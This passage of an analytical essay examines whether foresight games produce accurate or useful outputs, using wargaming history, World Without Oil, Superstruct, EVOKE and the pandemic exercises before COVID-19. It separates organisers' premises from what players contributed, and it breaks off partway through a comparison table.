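# Do participatory foresight games about technology produce useful or accurate outputs?

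## What are foresight games, and what would make their outputs accurate or useful?

A foresight game is an exercise in which people act or write inside an imagined future, such as an oil shortage, a pandemic or a race to build advanced AI. Armies have used these games the longest. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the modern practice began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing troop manoeuvres as a game. Emergency planners, health agencies, companies and universities now run foresight games too, for quite different purposes.

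Most foresight games take one of three forms. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to an unfolding scenario. A facilitator leads the discussion, which usually lasts a day or less. Event 201, a coronavirus exercise held in New York in October 2019, was a tabletop exercise. In a wargame, opposing or competing sides make decisions that change what happens next. The conflict need not be military. Intelligence Rising, in which teams playing governments and technology companies compete to develop AI, is a wargame by this definition, although its designers call it a tabletop exercise. In an alternate reality game, players go online, treat a fiction as if it were happening now, and add to it from their own lives. Players of World Without Oil did this in 2007 with an imagined oil shortage.

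Practitioners do not agree on the labels. A NATO handbook for newcomers to wargaming counts a facilitated discussion with no formal ruling on what happens as the loosest type of wargame. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the doctrine for US emergency planners, treats tabletop exercises and games as separate categories. So the label on a report is a weak guide to what happened in the exercise. It is more useful to know whether the players' decisions changed what happened next, and who worked out the change.

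### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a fictional city wants to examine a long failure of its water supply. The organisers first set the premise, which is the starting situation and assumptions. Here, criminals have hacked the city's only water treatment works and shut it down, and repairs will take ten days. The organisers then assign a role to each table: the mayor's office, the water company, the main hospital, and the criminals, who want a ransom.

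Turn one covers the first two days. Each table talks and then commits to a decision. The mayor asks neighbouring towns for water tankers, and the company refuses to pay. Someone then has to decide what follows from those choices, a step called adjudication. The facilitator might rule that half the tankers arrive, or roll dice to decide. NATO's handbook also describes adjudication by consensus among the players, computer models and fixed rules.

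Turn two opens with an inject, which is new information that the organisers introduce during play. In this game, a news bulletin reports that the hospital has cancelled dialysis. The mayor gives the hospital priority for the tankers, the criminals halve their demand, and the facilitator rules again. Then play stops and the players step out of their roles for a debrief. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes using the debrief to reveal what the facilitator had kept hidden and to record the players' disagreements with the rulings, partly as a check on the facilitator's biases. Some weeks later, the organisers write an after-action report that describes what happened and gives their recommendations.

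This exercise is a wargame because the table playing the criminals can respond. Without that table, it would be a tabletop exercise. If it were an alternate reality game, it would have no tables, and anyone in the city could post each day about how they were coping with dry taps.

A game's output consists of whatever comes out of play, including stories, decisions, lists of gaps and proposals. It is easy to confuse with the premise. The closure of the treatment works is part of the premise, and the organisers also wrote the dialysis bulletin before play began. The hospital's priority for the tankers is output, because a player thought of it. The ruling that half the tankers arrive is a mixture, because a player made the request and the facilitator decided the result. Avin and colleagues found that such decisions in their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how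 the world works.

If the after-action report concludes that the exercise revealed the city's dependence on a single treatment works, the organisers are reporting their own premise as a finding. In a large exercise, organisers may also script many of the events, and US planners keep a timeline of events to introduce so that every objective is tested. If a real event later resembles one of these scripted events, the credit belongs to the scriptwriters, and the match is not evidence that play produced foresight.

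### What a game is for

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, published a classification that sorts games that inform policy into four types by purpose. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classification.

A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and may evolve. The water exercise would do this if engineers and nurses played themselves while the organisers mapped the causes and effects they described. An alternative conditions game compares decisions made under different circumstances, so the organisers might run the exercise six times and change only whether the mayor faces an election that month. In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current practice, so the organisers might forbid them to use the city's existing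 emergency plan. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what players do against a standard, such as whether the hospital gets water within the 24 hours promised in the plan.

Foresight games are also very commonly used for teaching. NATO's handbook separates learning games, which give players experience of making decisions, from analytic games, which give organisers information about decisions.

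These purposes conflict. An instructor who wants students to feel how quickly trust breaks down will choose rules that make it break down. Bartels writes that in short classroom games, students make decisions in a world the teacher has designed entirely and have little room to bring in their own understanding. If class after class ends such a game in catastrophe, an outsider learns about the rules but very little about the world. Looser role-plays let players bring in far more of what they know, but the instructor cannot check it all, and Bartels warns that players may come away firmly convinced of things that are false.

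Evaluation is just as hard to combine with innovation. Players who think a superior is assessing them tend to stay close to the plan, and NATO's handbook notes that some refuse to make any decisions for fear of being judged. Innovation games have the opposite bias, because their organisers ask for unusual choices, which are a poor guide to what an ordinary official would do in a real situation. System exploration yields the experts' beliefs about the water system, which are evidence about the system itself only as far as the experts are right.

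Comparing conditions takes at least two runs, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that people can draw false lessons from a single run. Bartels makes a related point about innovation. Advocates of gaming often cite the US Naval War College, whose games between the world wars influenced the tactics of the Pacific campaign. Those games ran for decades, and a standing staff varied the scenario, roles and rules and did research between runs. Their success is therefore not good evidence for one-day workshops, which lack this repetition and research.

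The British and NATO handbooks both say that most games provide some experience and some information, though Francis McHugh's 1966 Naval War College manual advised designers to choose one as the primary objective. Problems arise when someone runs a game to train people and then cites what happened in it as a finding about the future.

### Four things that could be accurate

A game can be accurate in at least four ways. Its premise is accurate if criminals really do shut the treatment works. Its consequences are accurate if a ten-day shutdown would leave the hospital without dialysis by the third day. Its decisions are accurate if a real mayor in that position would send the tankers to the hospital first. Finally, if the organisers estimate the probability of the entire chain of events, that estimate may be about right.

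Each claim needs its own evidence. Given enough time, anyone can check a premise against the news. Checking the consequences requires a comparable event or a good technical model, and playing a game is a poor substitute for either. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, cautions that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. The same is true of how long a pump takes to repair. Testing decisions means comparing players with the people who held those roles. The probability claim can be tested only if someone stated a probability, and nobody in the water exercise did.

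In most games, the organisers ask what would follow if a certain event happened, without forecasting that it will. Under the US doctrine, for example, planners first set the objectives and then select a scenario for assessing them, which should be plausible, realistic and challenging. Risk assessments narrow the choice, but a planning team may well pick a flood because it strains the evacuation plan, even if another event is more likely.

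A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the distinction. The probability of a whole story is a product:

P(story) = P(premise) × P(consequences | premise) × P(decisions | premise and consequences)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the shutdown has a 5 per cent chance of happening within ten years, those consequences have a 50 per cent chance given the shutdown, and those decisions have a 40 per cent chance given both. The whole story then has a 1 in 100 chance, but the part produced in play has a 1 in 5 chance given the shutdown. In a real game, consequences and decisions alternate turn by turn, so there are more probabilities to multiply. Any detailed story is improbable, however sensible the players were. Pointing out that the story never happened, or that it could have, therefore shows very little.

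The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and NATO takes much the same position. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, thinks wargames are valuable for explaining how and why an outcome came about. Avin and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting decisions, and cite experiments in which people who played the parties to a conflict anticipated the real choices better than people who only thought about what the parties would do. But they also advise their own players that about one action in ten should be something with only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This is a sensible way to explore unlikely possibilities, but it means that the resulting play is deliberately not a best guess at what will happen.

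Hindsight can make a game look more predictive than it was. In a 1950 speech quoted in the British handbook, Admiral Chester Nimitz said that the war with Japan had been played through at the Naval War College by "so many people and in so many different ways" that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. With enough variations, some will resemble whatever happens. The games may well have prepared officers for a wide range of events, which is valuable, but that is different from identifying the right outcome beforehand. Judging how well the games predicted the war would require counting the misses too.

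### Kinds of usefulness

A game may be useful because it produces a new option. Between 1942 and 1945 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit replayed German submarine attacks on convoys. Its staff correctly concluded that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy, and they worked out tactics in response. The game's usefulness depended on its accuracy, since the tactics would have been worth little if that conclusion had been wrong.

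More often, players find a gap in a plan. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

Finding a gap does not close it, so changing plans is a separate kind of usefulness. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Grierson's game led the government to rework its mobilisation and cross-Channel plans and to plan jointly with Belgium. The ministry also credits the game with putting British troops in the right place in 1914, which would be the rarest kind of usefulness, better performance in a real event. This claim is much weaker than the others, because nine years of other decisions separate the game from the war, and the handbook's list of results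 includes the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France signed in April 1904, before the game took place. Showing that a game improved performance requires a real event and some idea of how the same people would have done without the game.

The remaining kind is a change in players' beliefs, which is probably the easiest to record because organisers can hand out a questionnaire before anyone leaves. It is also the easiest to overrate, because players who now take a threat more seriously may be better informed or may have absorbed the designer's assumptions.

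A foresight game can be useful even if its premise is false. *PIPDeploy* (Ghiga, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes a tabletop exercise that the World Health Organization supported for officials in charge of pandemic vaccines. Although the exercise was set in a fictional country, Timoa, participants said it helped them identify gaps in their own countries' plans. Their reports are the only evidence of that benefit, but the fictional setting is no reason to doubt them.

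The water exercise could be accurate but useless, or the reverse. Suppose that two years later criminals do shut the treatment works, repairs take nine days, the hospital cancels dialysis on the third day, and the mayor sends the tankers there first. The exercise was then accurate about its premise, its consequences and the decisions people made. But the after-action report had recommended closer co-operation between partners, nobody rewrote a plan, and the people who played have since changed jobs, so the city copes no better than it would have without the exercise. Dougherty's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* makes a similar complaint about the pandemic games that preceded COVID-19.

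Now suppose that nobody ever attacks the works. During turn two, the hospital's facilities manager had asked what hose fitting the tankers carry and learned that it does not match the hospital's inlet, so the hospital bought an adaptor. The next winter a water main bursts in the street outside, which nobody at the exercise had imagined, and the tankers connect within the hour. The attack, the ransom, the negotiation and the ten-day repair never happened, but the adaptor was still useful because a hospital without mains water needs a tanker whatever the cause.

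## What did players of World Without Oil and later online games produce?

World Without Oil ran from 30 April to 1 June 2007. A few hundred people wrote, filmed and phoned in about 1,500 reports of their lives in a fictional oil shortage. Ken Eklund, a freelance game designer in San Jose, California, had proposed the game to the Independent Television Service (ITVS), a non-profit that funds work for American public television. Jane McGonigal, a designer who later led two much larger online games, joined the team shortly before it opened.

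### Thirty-two days, thirty-two weeks

The Transliteracies Project, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, described in 2008 how the organisers introduced the game with a back story. Early visitors to the website found a chat among eight fictional friends who had met when a blizzard stranded them at Denver airport. A character named Nico had given them reason to expect an oil shortage on 30 April. Players who wrote to the friends often received links to real articles about energy shortages and survivalism, so some of them had done background reading before play began.

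Once the game opened, each day stood for a week of the crisis. The organisers announced the new week's conditions, which were the price and availability of fuel, according to the Internet Archive. Petrol went above $7 a gallon in the game, compared with about $3 in the United States that spring. Players then reported how the week had gone, writing as themselves about their own towns. Eklund told The Escapist (2007), a games magazine, that his team posted each report within a few hours of receiving it.

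The organisers also picked themes from each day's reports and wrote them into the next day's news. In *World Without Oil Game Engine Diagram*, Eklund gives tourism as an example. Players described how the shortage was devastating it, and the organisers "adopted and amplified that theme", so the next day the other players were writing about a world in which tourism was collapsing.

By the seventeenth week of the game, oil supply was running 5 per cent below demand, according to ITVS's mid-game release, *World Without Oil* (2007). Players reported rationing in Bristol, abandoned cars blocking streets in Chicago, and workers sharing downtown apartments in Philadelphia. When the game closed, the organisers announced that petrol had settled at around $5.60. In the game, more than 2 million people had lost their jobs, riots had caused more than $1 billion of damage, and some Americans were living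 in government camps outside the cities and doing farm work. "We provided the narrative skeleton," Eklund said in ITVS's closing release, also titled *World Without Oil* (2007), and the players "fleshed out the story". The petrol price was part of that skeleton, but the riots could have come from either the organisers or the players.

Players also received missions, many suggested by other players. The Transliteracies Project lists "ped parties" (social events within walking or cycling distance of home), guerrilla gardening, meals made from local food, and finding a friend a new way to commute. The organisers promised 100 awards for outstanding contributions. Each award paid for a one-ton cut in carbon dioxide emissions.

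Eklund has given inconsistent accounts of the missions in World Without Oil. In a mailing-list discussion in March 2013, he credited McGonigal with the game's "missions" and "awards". Later that week, in an exchange preserved in Pederson (2013), *Ken, Claudia and Paolo*, he told the same list that the game had no missions and no official guidance. The game did have missions, which were small and domestic.

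### Fewer authors than advertised

Press accounts gave the impression that many people took part in World Without Oil. ITVS counted about 60,000 visitors and more than 1,800 people who signed up. Education Week (2008) reported that 1,800 participants sent in thousands of posts, videos and images, and Santa Clara Magazine's *Alternate reality* described Eklund and 68,000 people making up the story together.

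Jafari Naimi and Meyers (2015), in *Collective Intelligence or Group Think*, analysed 1,554 contributions and found that 322 players had made them, fewer than one in five of the people who signed up and about one in 190 of those who visited. Players averaged just under five contributions each, but *Lessons on crowdsourcing from the World Without Oil*, a summary of the work by the blogger Gaskell, reports that most contributed only a handful of items while just over 10 per cent supplied the bulk. If that means 10 per cent of the 322, about 35 people wrote most of the record. The organisers also wrote blogs as fictional characters, so part of what visitors read came from the people running the game.

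According to Gaskell, this pattern is very similar to that of other crowdsourced projects, so it is not peculiar to World Without Oil, but it does limit what anyone can conclude from the reports. Thirty-five prolific players are enough for an innovation game, in Bartels's sense, because a single good idea is enough. But anyone who wants to know how Americans would behave in an oil shortage needs a larger and more representative sample than 35 keen volunteers. Eklund says that his games attract people who already care about the subject.

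### Why the reports resembled one another

Jafari Naimi and Meyers also read a sample of the contributions closely. Most of the dominant themes concerned how the crisis affected the way people got around, and players responded with what the researchers call "micro-sustainability solutions", small changes that one household can make. In a summary, Gaskell adds that most proposals were for individuals rather than whole systems, and that social justice, health, security and governance were largely absent.

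Most of the players' reports were about bicycles and vegetable gardens, but a few looked further. One player, a soldier serving in Iraq, used the military term "Red Zones" for neighbourhoods where the police no longer respond to calls. Eklund mentions this report with some pride, and rightly, since it concerns how a city government would ration its services.

The researchers blame the design for what they call groupthink, citing how the organisers framed the problem, how feedback worked, and the lack of anyone with expert knowledge.

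It is easy to see how the framing could have had this effect. Every week the organisers announced a petrol price and asked people how their lives were changing. Most people who answer that honestly will start with the drive to work. Nobody asked what the transport department should do, and few players were in a position to know. (Whether premises in general push players towards describing problems is a larger question, for which one game is thin evidence.)

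The feedback changes what agreement among players means. Players read the latest reports before writing new ones. The organisers had already chosen which themes to promote, and their missions and awards showed what a good contribution looked like. Suppose 40 players then mention the collapse of tourism. They may have thought of it independently, or one may have thought of it and the other 39 may have read about it in the game. Their agreement adds weight to the prediction only if they thought of it independently. In her own summary on the University of Washington's *Collaborative Games* page, Jafari Naimi argues that the stories designers add or highlight steer the game, and that the emphasis on "positive" responses can push members to conform.

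No one in the game had the job of checking whether players' remedies would work. If a player wrote that a back garden had fed a family of four through the winter, the claim stood unless another player knew it was wrong. Gaskell reports that many players picked up false and misleading ideas as a result.

The counts are solid, but the explanation for them is less certain. The study covered one game, with one framing and one feedback system, so it can't show what the same people would have written under a different design. The players' own tastes could also be a cause, since people who volunteered in 2007 to spend a month imagining life without oil may well have cycled and composted already.

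Eklund has a fair defence of the feedback. In his account of the game's design, he says that video and blogging sites have no overarching story and nobody curating towards a goal, and that adding both made World Without Oil playable. Without them, he might have collected 1,500 unconnected essays. But a shared story means the contributions are no longer independent, so a designer who wants forecasts would have to collect each player's guess before showing players one another's.

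The game designer Paolo, who works as Molleindustria, raised a related doubt in *playing World Without Oil* (2013). He wrote that he had followed the game closely and found no examples of players building on each other's work to produce something unexpected, or anything more than a short essay. Eklund replied by discussing how it feels to be inside a story and gave no examples, although he had given a magazine several possible ones a few years earlier.

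### Despair, adaptation and an award

Eklund told Santa Clara Magazine that the game's players first cut their spending on piano lessons and weekend trips. As the crisis deepened, they described overwhelmed public transport and hundreds of abandoned homes far from the cities. About two-thirds of the way through they hit rock bottom, and then they began to imagine adapting by planting gardens, sharing rides and pooling resources with neighbours. Eklund said they found their lives "more human, more intentional", and that the game "really was a kind of preparedness drill".

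The players may well have turned towards adaptation, but the organisers controlled the conditions. They asked for solutions from the start and gave awards for coping. They also set the price, and eased the crisis by lowering it from over $7 to about $5.60 by the final week. The players recovered their spirits under these conditions, which does not show that they would do so in a real crisis.

The evidence that World Without Oil worked as a drill, leaving players better at something, comes from their letters, some of which ITVS quoted in its closing release. One player reported a lower electricity bill. Another wrote, "I'm a different person thanks to WWO." These changes are probably real, and many foresight games have less to show than a lower electricity bill. But the producers chose the quotations for a press release, and nobody compared the players with similar people who had not played.

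The organisers' account of the game's purpose changed, which affects how much the researchers' criticism matters. At the 2007 launch, Eklund said that only the collective imagination could work out the "complex rippling effects" of an oil shock, and that understanding one was a step towards preventing it. ITVS's launch announcement, *World Without Oil, First Alternate Reality Game*, promised an attempt to solve a real-world problem. By 2013 Eklund was saying that he had never intended any real-world impact beyond giving people an "engine of expression", in keeping with ITVS's mission of putting unheard voices in the media. The criticism holds against the 2007 promises, but if the aim was expression, the 1,500 personal stories are a success and it hardly matters that most were about commuting.

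In 2022 the game won a Peabody Award, a respected American prize for broadcasting and digital media. The citation, on the Peabody Awards' *World Without Oil* page, honours the game's "groundbreaking fusion" of two kinds of game and its fostering of creativity and community for the public good. The award is good evidence that experienced judges admired the form 15 years later, but it is not evidence about oil shortages, because the jurors did not set out to compare the players' reports with anything. Eklund has said the game's earlier awards meant people saw that crowdsourcing beats expert opinion on some questions. Showing that would require asking experts and players the same question and then finding out the answer.

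### Players' reports and real shortages

Eklund told Santa Clara Magazine that the players foresaw the rise of Russia and Venezuela and the decline of American car makers that depended on large vehicles. He added that they were quick to imagine street-level effects that experts had overlooked, such as "pump rage", bicycle theft and sudden food shortages.

The car industry is the most impressive item on Eklund's list. General Motors and Chrysler both went bankrupt in 2009, after a rise in petrol prices and a collapse in credit. The match is partial because the game's premise had no credit collapse. Eklund also chose from 1,500 reports about two years after the game, when the car makers' troubles were already in the news. His list, like Admiral Nimitz's remark about the Pacific war, leaves out the misses. The pump rage is weak evidence of foresight because Americans had already queued and fought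 at filling stations in the shortages of the 1970s, which some players were old enough to remember.

None of these items is about the adaptations that fill most of the record. A proper test of those would need a real price shock, measurements of traffic, bus and train tickets, and fuel and bicycle sales before and after it, and a figure from the game to compare them with. The record is weakest on the last of these. A player who wrote "I now cycle to work" told readers what one person thought they would do, and neither Eklund nor ITVS used such reports to estimate how many people would cycle or how much less fuel they would buy. Even a well-measured shortage could therefore confirm only that some people cycle when petrol is expensive, which was already known.

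The organisers' premise, by contrast, does contain numbers that someone could check. Suppose the peak price went with a shortfall of about 5 per cent, the figure for week 17. Then the price had to rise from $3 to $7, or by about 133 per cent, to make people use 5 per cent less:

5 ÷ 133 ≈ 0.04

So drivers would be cutting their use by only about 0.4 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in price. If real drivers cut back more readily, a 5 per cent shortage would not push petrol past $7 or cause a crisis as harsh as the one in the story, with its job losses and riots. The players' reports might still be a sensible account of life at $7 a gallon. The link between the shortage and the price is the most checkable part of World Without Oil, and someone could test it without reading the players' reports.

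Eklund, who had set the price of fuel in the game, told The Escapist he had learned from the effects of that price that withdrawal from cheap oil was "going to be much worse than I thought".

### Superstruct: asking for inventions

In autumn 2008 the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California, where McGonigal was working, launched a game called Superstruct. The institute presented it as a way to make forecasts with thousands of people at once. Its premise was much larger than an oil shortage. The institute's *Superstruct! Play the game, invent the future* (2008) is a mock press release, dated 2019, in which a fictional body announces that five "super-threats" are likely to cause humanity's collapse by 2042. In this scenario, there are more than 250 million climate refugees, food is running short, and rival interests are fighting over biofuel.

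The institute took the background of its games from its own forecasting research, and told players, "we'll show you the world as it might look in 2019". The players' part was to show what it was like to live there. Unlike World Without Oil, Superstruct also asked them to invent "superstructures", meaning new ways for people and organisations to work together against the threats. In *SUPERSTRUCT*, its later report to players, the institute counted more than 500 superstructures, more than 1,000 stories and more than 500 discussions.

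The quality of the proposals is harder to judge because most readers encountered them through the institute's analysts. A team spent five months on the material, then published a map of five "big shifts", with titles such as "Alternative Wealth" and "A Governance Renaissance", in the institute's *2009 Ten-Year Forecast* (2009). They also grouped the players' ideas into "ecologies", one of which began with a player's proposal for a game that would use real gardens to promote urban farming. The analysts added the idea that this game belonged to a new institutional landscape. They were writing for the institute's own forecast and also drew on its essays about governance and geoengineering.

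Superstruct's scoring had a flaw like the one Gaskell describes in World Without Oil, where contributors won credit for quantity. The game kept a running "survival horizon", the year by which humanity faced collapse. At the end of October, in *Superstruct*, a progress report on its blog, the institute told players that their participation had moved the horizon from 2043 to 2048. By then they had created 442 superstructures. Crediting players with five more years of human survival because many of them had joined in is a good way to keep them posting, but it doesn't show whether any of the 442 ideas would work.

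Here too, most of those who registered did little. The institute counted more than 7,000 players, although *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, Behavioral Scientist's interview with McGonigal, puts the figure at nearly 10,000. Players started roughly 2,000 stories, discussions and superstructures in total, so at least 5,000 or so of the 7,000 started none. The institute drew a lesson from such low participation. On its next platform, players wrote very short, Twitter-like responses to a possible development, which kept the effort of taking part to a minimum (Institute for the Future, 2010).

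### EVOKE: a course with a story

EVOKE, which McGonigal designed for the World Bank in 2010, was mainly a teaching game. The bank's training arm spent $500,000 on it, and the World Bank (2010) announced it as a way to get young people, especially in Africa, to start solving problems such as hunger, disease and conflict. It ran for ten weeks. Each week players read an episode of a comic strip set in 2020 about a secret network of innovators. In one episode, the network rescues Tokyo when it is about to run out of rice. Players then did three short tasks, in which they learned something, acted on it locally, and imagined themselves in the future. Players who finished all ten weeks earned a certificate. Those who also submitted a project plan, called an "evokation", could win a mentor, $1,000 or a trip to Washington.

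Robert Hawkins, who worked on EVOKE at the World Bank, published the game's figures in the bank's *EVOKE Reflections*. In these figures, participation falls steeply as the task gets harder. They are easiest to read beside those of the two earlier games.

| | World Without Oil (2007) | Superstruct (2008) | EVOKE (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | about 60,000 | no figure | 177,673 |
| Registered | over 1,800 | over 7,000 | 19,324 |
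| Contributed | 322 | no figure | 4,693 "active" |
| Finished the course | not applicable | not applicable | 223 |
| Main output | 1,554 contributions | over 500 superstructures, over 1,000 stories | over 23,500 blog posts, 74 project plans |

EVOKE beat every target its organisers had set, but they had hoped for only 70 finishers and seven project plans. Waddington (2013), an education researcher, thought these targets suspiciously low in his case study *A Parallel World for the World Bank*. He pointed out that only 223 players finished, though finishing took just one small task a week, and that the bank never explained what it meant by "active". The game cost $500,000, or about $2,200 per finisher and $6,800 per project plan.

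Waddington then looked at the winning plans, the closest thing EVOKE produced to proposed interventions. One top prize went to a website where anyone could post ideas for reviving Buffalo, New York. By the time he was writing, all that remained of it was an unused Facebook page and Twitter feed. He thought some other plans were more realistic, including an experimental orchard in India, but judged most of them poorly specified and unlikely to succeed. He also noticed how narrowly the story had defined what counted as a solution. In episode after episode, governments are helpless and entrepreneurs solve the problem at a profit. Players who then wrote business plans were following the premise at least as much as thinking for themselves, although that is not much of a fault in a course on social enterprise.

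The bank also hired the Natoma Group to evaluate EVOKE independently. The second part of Hawkins's *EVOKE Reflections* gives the preliminary findings. The evaluators had more than 500 survey replies and 15 interviews, four of them with people who had run the game. They concluded that EVOKE had met its objectives and had a strong effect on players' ideas about global and local challenges. In a set of results on African players, 21 of 35 respondents reported a strong effect on "thinking big" about the future.

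The survey replies are players' opinions of their own progress, and they come only from players who chose to answer. The 500 replies amount to fewer than 3 per cent of those who registered, and the evaluators had no comparison group. The evaluators suggested that the game's most valuable contribution was perhaps to connect young innovators with one another, but the replies showed less effect on building a network of colleagues and friends than on most other things. Nobody was claiming in 2010 that players' ideas of 2020 would be right, and the evaluators' ten objectives, which included creative thinking, teamwork, confidence and fun, did not cover accuracy.

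### Who foresaw 2020?

That claim came later, when a respiratory pandemic spread from China in 2020 and former players wrote to McGonigal to say that they felt ready. Journalists took notice, and a typical headline was Fast Company Middle East's *This game designer predicted COVID 10 years ago*. *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats* (Samuel, 2022), an interview for the news site Vox, says in its introduction that McGonigal had asked nearly 20,000 people to simulate a respiratory pandemic that starts in China in 2020.

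McGonigal tells Samuel that the organisers gave every player the same scenario, with a global respiratory pandemic, requests to quarantine and possible school closures. The organisers also supplied the other parallels with later events that people mention. Fordham Now's *In New Book, Jane McGonigal Shares How to See* lists wildfires, a failing power grid and a group spreading conspiracy theories online as things that she asked the players of EVOKE to envision. Her advice for making such forecasts is to pay attention to what experts are already warning about. Credit for foreseeing a pandemic therefore belongs to the epidemiologists and to the designers who listened to them, not to the players.

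The designers also included much that did not happen. There were nowhere near 250 million climate refugees in 2019, and Tokyo did not run out of rice in 2020. One game had five super-threats and the other had ten weekly episodes, so some resemblance to the real 2020 was likely.

The pandemic was also a smaller part of EVOKE than later accounts suggest. Waddington, who described the game seven years before COVID-19, found the word "pandemic" in the opening list of problems, between poverty and education. None of the ten weekly episodes is named after a pandemic, though one may have included it. Their topics include food security, water shortages, the future of money and "crisis networking". Superstruct is a better candidate for a game that anticipated COVID-19, because an outbreak of respiratory illness was one of its five threats.

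McGonigal makes a stronger claim about what players added. The organisers asked players when they would break a quarantine order, and she told Samuel that the most common answer was to attend religious worship. Players who practised wearing masks in public reported discomfort and awkwardness. Mothers worried about how they would work if the schools closed. She adds weddings, nightclubs and funerals to the things people would not give up in a passage from her book *Imaginable*, quoted by the health-care conference organiser RISE. "People did what our players predicted they would do," she writes, adding that these gatherings became superspreading events.

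Players said which gatherings they would still attend despite a deadly virus, and their answers were broadly right. Behavioral Scientist reports that these answers came from Superstruct and that McGonigal already considered them the most important findings in 2008. That helps her case, since it means she did not single them out only in hindsight. But the organisers had asked about breaking quarantine, so the players were not the ones who spotted that compliance would be a problem. They contributed a list of the exceptions they would make, naming the gatherings that mattered most to them. A plain questionnaire might have produced the same list, but no one ran one alongside the game to find out.

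How useful the list would have been to a health official in 2020 depends on details that McGonigal does not give. She says that worship came first, but not how many players answered, how many named worship, or what share would have stayed at home. She also describes what players got right but not what they got wrong. Superstruct's players wrote more than 1,000 stories about life in 2019, and the institute kept them online after the game. A researcher could measure the players' accuracy by counting how many of the quarantine stories came true.

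## Did pandemic exercises foresee what happened in COVID-19?

Superstruct's players were volunteers writing from home, but the best-known pandemic exercises of the next decade mostly used officials and executives, some of whom had held the jobs they were playing. Three took place in the United States shortly before COVID-19: Clade X in May 2018, Crimson Contagion in August 2019 and Event 201 in October 2019. The organisers published slides, models or reports, so readers can check which details matched the real pandemic and who supplied them.

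### Three exercises and their scripts

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre that studies epidemics and biological threats, ran Clade X as a day-long tabletop exercise in a Washington hotel. Ten players acted as senior officials advising the president. According to the center's *Clade X*, Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, played the CDC director. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the majority leader.

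In the premise, a new respiratory virus breaks out in Frankfurt and Caracas. A fringe group that wants fewer people on Earth made it by putting genes from the deadly Nipah virus into a parainfluenza virus. The designers made it as lethal as SARS and about as contagious as flu, according to the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018). In the centre's press release, *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), the virus kills 150 million people within a year, including 15 million in the United States.

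The players met four times, and at each meeting staff briefed them and asked for decisions, such as whether the president should suspend flights from Germany and Venezuela or whether Washington should take over a quarantine in Massachusetts. The players were reacting to a script they had not seen, according to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018) published the slides, which include the exercise's six policy recommendations. These come before the slide on what players will take away from the day. According to the press release, staff would analyse the players' unscripted discussions "in the weeks ahead", so the centre had written its recommendations before it analysed what the players said.

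Crimson Contagion was far larger. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it for four days as a functional exercise, in which people work from real operations centres and contact one another as they would in an emergency. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) reports that 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations took part. In the scenario, tourists bring a new strain of H7N9 bird flu home from China, and doctors in Chicago are the first to detect it in the United States. The exercise starts 47 days after the first US case. The scenario includes a forecast of 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead.

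The Johns Hopkins centre held Event 201, a three-and-a-half-hour pandemic exercise, in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists 15 players from business, government and public health, including George Gao, the head of China's CDC. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months. Between mock news broadcasts, the players discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communications. They could offer advice, but Gizmodo's *We're Not Ready for the Next Pandemic* compared the session to "a hopeless boss battle in a video game".

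### What matched, and who supplied it

In August 2020, Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* listed what pandemic exercises had anticipated and what they had missed. The list looks different when the exercises' premises are separated from their outputs.

| What happened in COVID-19 | Clade X | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
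| Travel bans leaked | Match (premise): cases reach the US despite a flight ban | Not tested: the virus is already in the US (premise) | Partial match (premise): countries that control the virus import it again |
| People with mild symptoms spread the virus | Match (premise) | Partial match (premise): travellers board flights before they feel ill | Match (premise) |
| Medical equipment ran short | Match (premise): a briefing announces shortages | Match (output): officials find that US factories and imports cannot meet demand | Little on equipment; organisers recommend stockpiling vaccines and drugs |
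| Federal and state authorities were at odds | Match (premise): disputes with governors | Match (output): states do not know whom to ask for supplies | Not covered |
| Schools closed at different times | Partial match (premise): many schools close | Match (output): the variation confuses participants | Not covered |
| Misinformation spread | Not a main theme | Not a main theme | Match (premise): organisers schedule a session on communications |
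| Early US tests failed | Miss (premise): the CDC has a test by week four | Miss (premise): play starts on day 47 | Miss |
| Leaders rejected their health agencies' advice | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Vaccination began within a year | Miss (premise): a vaccine will probably take over 12 months | Not comparable: a partly matched flu vaccine is in stock (premise) | Miss (premise): no vaccine is possible in the first year |
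| The US was among the worst hit | Match (premise): 15 million of 150 million deaths | No comparison with other countries | No comparison between countries |

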